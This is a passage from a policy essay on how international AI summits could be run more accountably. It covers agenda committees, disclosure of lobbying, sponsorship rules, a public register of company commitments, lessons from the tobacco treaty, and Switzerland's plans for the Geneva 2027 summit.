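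The Internet Governance Project called the conference "a badly done process". The organisers chose who sat on the executive and drafting committees, and people who wanted to attend had to submit an expression of interest and wait for approval. The executive committee's chair and co-chairs were four Latin Americans and two Europeans. Consultation consisted mainly of a long survey, but the organisers never compiled the results, and the final document did not refer to them.

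The critics also complained that the organisers had systematically left out North Americans, so they may not have been impartial, but their complaint about the survey does not depend on who made it. If the organisers of a conference about fair participation could collect people's views and give no sign of having used them, a summit needs duties that outsiders can check, such as publishing survey results by a set date.

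The Project also objected that the guidelines were written as if there were no conflicts of interest or limits on money. This warning is useful for AI because developers and the people affected by their models want different things, and good procedures will not change that.

### Choosing the agenda

A host could appoint a committee of, say, 20 people to propose the agenda, with five each from governments, companies, civil society and research. The host would invite nominations, publish its selection criteria and explain its choices. The IGF's advisory committee shows that balanced membership is possible, but that people will suspect favouritism if officials choose the members without explaining why.

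The committee should not require consensus, because one group could then keep a subject off the agenda by objecting. A better rule would be to include any subject that a third of the members support. For example, seven members could put child safety on the agenda even if all five company members opposed it.

The obvious drawback is a crowded programme. The host might also ignore the committee, because whoever pays for a summit and takes the blame for it will want to make the final decision. France's steering committee and working groups had an uneven effect on its summit. A host could keep the final decision but publish its reasons whenever it removes a subject, which would at least show who removed it.

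Balance between groups can also be misleading. Someone in a research seat may depend on a developer's funding, and a start-up may want stricter rules for its largest competitors. Committee members therefore need to disclose their interests too.

### Disclosing interests

A summit could easily adapt ICANN's disclosure code for its committee members, speakers and working groups. This would have few drawbacks beyond some paperwork and the loss of a few people whose clients insist on secrecy.

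But ICANN's participants draft policy themselves, while officials write a summit's declaration. A company can talk to those officials, and ICANN's code does not require governments to reveal who has lobbied them. A summit would therefore need to publish a list of the host's meetings with companies about the declaration, along with any wording the companies proposed. Campaigners could link Google and Microsoft to a change in the EU's AI code only because they obtained confidential papers.

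Some companies would respond by lobbying another government, which could then present their wording as its own. The rule would work much better if every delegation followed it, but a host can control only its own officials.

### Paying for the summit

Public funding would solve only a small part of the problem, because a host that wants data centres would still have a reason to please companies. But it is worth having because it is a relatively cheap way to avoid the suspicion that sponsorship creates.

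If a host needs company money, it could put all contributions into one fund, publish each amount and give donors no say in how the fund is spent. This would prevent donors from buying a particular session or speaking slot. Some would probably give less, since sponsors often want publicity.

Some of the money should pay for people to attend. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May with the Swiss organisers and more than 65 participants from five regions. Participants most consistently asked for travel funding and help with visas. As a rough illustration, bringing 150 people to Geneva at 4,000 Swiss francs each would cost 600,000 francs. Attending would not guarantee them any influence, but they can't have much without it.

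### Companies as witnesses

Declarations and companies' commitments need different rules. A declaration records what governments have agreed, so companies do not need to write any of it. They could instead submit written evidence, such as how long a test takes or why a proposed measure would fail. The organisers would publish this evidence and keep only real security details private. The International AI Safety Report already treats companies' comments in a similar way.

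Companies have to help write their own commitments, since nobody else can make promises on their behalf. Governments can still invite others to comment on the drafts and refuse to announce promises that are too vague.

Developers may take less interest in a summit where they have less control, and some might send a junior lobbyist instead of a chief executive. This would matter if the summit needed a promise that only the chief executive could make, but much less if it needed an explanation of a testing method, which an engineer could probably give better.

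### Answering rejected proposals

Organisers should also explain why they rejected a proposal. ICANN's failure to do so was one of the breaches the review panel found in the .org case.

Responding to comments would take a lot of work. A consultation could attract thousands of them, many copied from a template, and companies could use long submissions to exhaust everybody else. A page limit would help, as would answering each argument once, however many people make it. For example, if 2,000 people ask for a ban on facial recognition in public places and the organisers refuse, they can publish one reply that gives the number of requests and the reason for refusing.

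A host can still give a bad reason, but other governments and journalists can challenge it while the text is in draft. This is hard to do when a proposal disappears without explanation.

### Keeping track of promises

Participants in a workshop described by the Global Network Initiative wanted a public register listing each commitment with a named owner and a deadline. They also wanted reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. They suggested borrowing from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each other's human rights records, by giving each commitment a traffic-light rating. The group from Asia proposed that anyone applying to run a session should say who would own and review any commitment made there.

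The workshop participants were not a representative sample. The Global Network Initiative is also not a neutral observer of company accountability, because it brings technology companies together with academics and human rights groups, and its own model was one of those discussed. Still, a register is a modest request, because the outside groups that counted how many companies had published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit were already doing part of the work it would require.

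Their experience also suggests a weakness in traffic-light ratings, which give a company a green light for publishing a promised framework even if the framework is bad. The register should therefore accept only promises that have a date, a responsible person and a result that someone else can check. That would probably mean fewer promises and a less impressive announcement.

Somebody also has to run the register after the host has moved on. The previous, current and next hosts could jointly fund a small office on a multi-year contract. But hosts may not want to embarrass companies they are asking for investment, so it would be better if the office could publish its findings without the hosts' approval.

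### The tobacco treaty's alternative

A stricter approach is to keep companies out. Under Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, governments must protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". According to guidelines adopted in 2008, officials should deal with the industry only to the extent strictly necessary to regulate it, and in public whenever possible. They should not accept its voluntary codes in place of enforceable rules, or include its employees in their delegations to the treaty's meetings.

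The guidelines are based on the view that the industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled. That makes sense for cigarettes, which harm people when used as intended. But many uses of AI benefit both the developer and the public, such as helping a doctor notice a dangerous drug combination. Developers' interests conflict with the public's on narrower questions, like how long to test a model before releasing it.

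Health officials could also study smoking without help from cigarette companies, by following smokers over time, but outsiders can't study an unreleased model without its developer's help. This is the main reason to keep developers involved, but that doesn't mean they need to be in the negotiations. Tobacco companies also had important private knowledge, and much of it became public in the 1990s, when litigation in the United States forced the companies to release millions of internal documents.

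A summit has no court to enforce its decisions, so if it excluded developers, it would mostly lose the information and promises they offer. Had governments followed the tobacco guidelines, they would probably have turned down the Seoul commitments as well. That would have been a mistake, unless the commitments had replaced a law that governments would otherwise soon have passed.

Some of the tobacco guidelines would still suit a summit. Governments could keep developers' employees out of their delegations and state in the declaration that no voluntary promise replaces a law. They should apply the same rules to state-owned or state-supported developers, as the guidelines do to state tobacco companies.

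### One promise from draft to progress report

An invented example shows how the rules might work together. In January 2027, a developer sends the organisers a draft promise to "work with appropriate partners on testing our most advanced models". The organisers publish the draft and ask for comments.

A government testing institute replies that it needs at least 30 days with each model. It also wants a version without safety filters, because filters can hide what the model could do without them. A civil society group asks for 90 days and full publication of the results. The developer gives evidence that 90 days would be very expensive and that publishing the full results could help attackers.

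The organisers publish their answer. They accept 30 days because the institute considers it long enough, and they agree that some results are too dangerous to publish. But they decide that the institute should write the public summary, and refuse to register the promise until the developer makes it more specific. The developer eventually agrees to the following:

> From 1 September 2027, we will give the institute every new frontier model, with and without safety filters, at least 30 days before release. The institute will publish its own summary.

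The register lists the executive responsible and a review date of February 2028. By then, the developer has released three models. The institute received the first 41 days before release, the second 33 days before, and the third only nine days before. The developer says the third was an update and therefore not "new". The institute replies that the third model solved far more hacking tasks than the second.

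The progress report records two promises kept and one in dispute, and includes both explanations. It also recommends a clearer definition, which counts a model as new if it does substantially better than its predecessor on an agreed set of dangerous tasks.

Nobody can fine the developer, and it might reject the new definition. But a legislator who reads the report would know that the institute got 21 fewer days than the developer had promised, and which word caused the dispute. The original draft would have let the developer claim success after one phone call with a "partner".

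### The plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

| Possible rule | What Switzerland had announced by August 2026 |
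|---|---|
| Balanced agenda committee | A government-appointed delegate coordinates the work; no such committee in the published plans |
| Disclosure of interests | No rules for participants in the published plans |
| Public or pooled funding | About 6 million francs for the main event; sponsors allowed |
| Companies as witnesses | Companies invited along with other groups; no separate role specified |
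| Reasons for rejected proposals | Open consultations, but no stated duty to answer |
| Tracking of promises | A wish for lasting results and continuity, but no register |

The delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She is an encouraging choice because she has led a large international scientific organisation and did not come from an AI company. But a government department is still responsible for the preparations, and its minister, Albert Rösti, has views about the result. In July, he called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). Two days later, he said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026).

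Those positions are compatible, but together they could produce a summit at which many people speak and little gets decided.

In January, the Swiss Federal Council (2026) said that its existing budget covered the summit's costs and that third parties would add to it. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it promises that financial contributions "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". Outsiders can't check that promise without a list of sponsors and amounts. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that in September Rösti was confident the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget. A small budget makes sponsors more useful, so the organisers should publish the list before they settle the agenda.

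The promise also covers only money. digitalswitzerland, which promotes Switzerland's digital economy, calls its AI action plan "an instrumental tool in shaping an impactful agenda" for Geneva and wants to help Swiss companies benefit from the summit. This isn't improper, and an open campaign is easier to judge than a private one. But the organisers should say which of its ideas they adopt, just as they should with ideas from a human rights group.

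Anyone can propose an event for the "Road to Geneva", a series of meetings and consultations before the summit. This is similar to India's approach, which let many more people speak but gave them little influence on the declaration. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) summarises what participants in an earlier consultation wanted, but attributes none of it to named individuals because the discussion was under the Chatham House rule. People may have spoken more freely as a result, but readers can't tell which ideas came from companies.

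The Swiss government seems willing to improve on earlier summits. At the May workshop, its officials said they wanted to make the series more continuous and were thinking about how to make it more permanent. They could start with a register, which would not require a treaty or a new organisation, but they would need the next host to keep it going. The president of Switzerland has named the United Arab Emirates as the host for 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026), while the officials at the workshop said only that the UAE and Japan were both interested in hosting.

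Swiss politicians are also pressing the government. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members of parliament from every parliamentary group want global AI risks at the centre of the summit. One of them, the Green politician Andrey (2026), called in *Parldigi direkt* for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks and for independent testing, since developers still largely test their own models. Andrey suggested that Switzerland's national cybersecurity testing institute could do some of the testing.

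The government rejected a motion for international rules on severe AI risks but partly shared its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Andrey wrote that the government supported a cross-party motion, apparently a different one, asking for more ambition and the money to support it. If parliament provides that money, it would be better spent on independent testing than on a larger venue.

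### The UN dialogue and the Manchester Compact

Governments could also adopt such rules at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its programme covered opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety and human rights, according to the United Nations (2026). The Dialogue has a joint secretariat drawn from several UN bodies and receives an annual report from the UN's scientific panel, which Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair.

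The Dialogue therefore has some of the permanence that the summits lack, and could be a sensible place to keep a register of commitments. But its purpose is to let governments and others exchange views, as Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* explains. Companies have made their main collective promises at the summits, and might be less willing to make them in front of every UN member. The United States, which opposed the appointment of the scientific panel, might also object to the UN checking on American companies.

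British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a more specific proposal on 30 November 2026, when he called for a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

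The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the countries where most leading developers are based, but it would leave out most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The G20 changes its chair every year and has no permanent secretariat, so the compact would need its own way to check compliance.

Having several venues lets governments try again if one fails, but also lets companies put their effort into the one with the weakest rules. Small civil society groups can't afford to attend them all. The Latin American group at the May workshop called this "summit proliferation" and wanted Switzerland to make the processes more consistent. A shared register would help, because a developer that promised 30 days of testing in Geneva could not easily offer the G20 two weeks and present it as progress.
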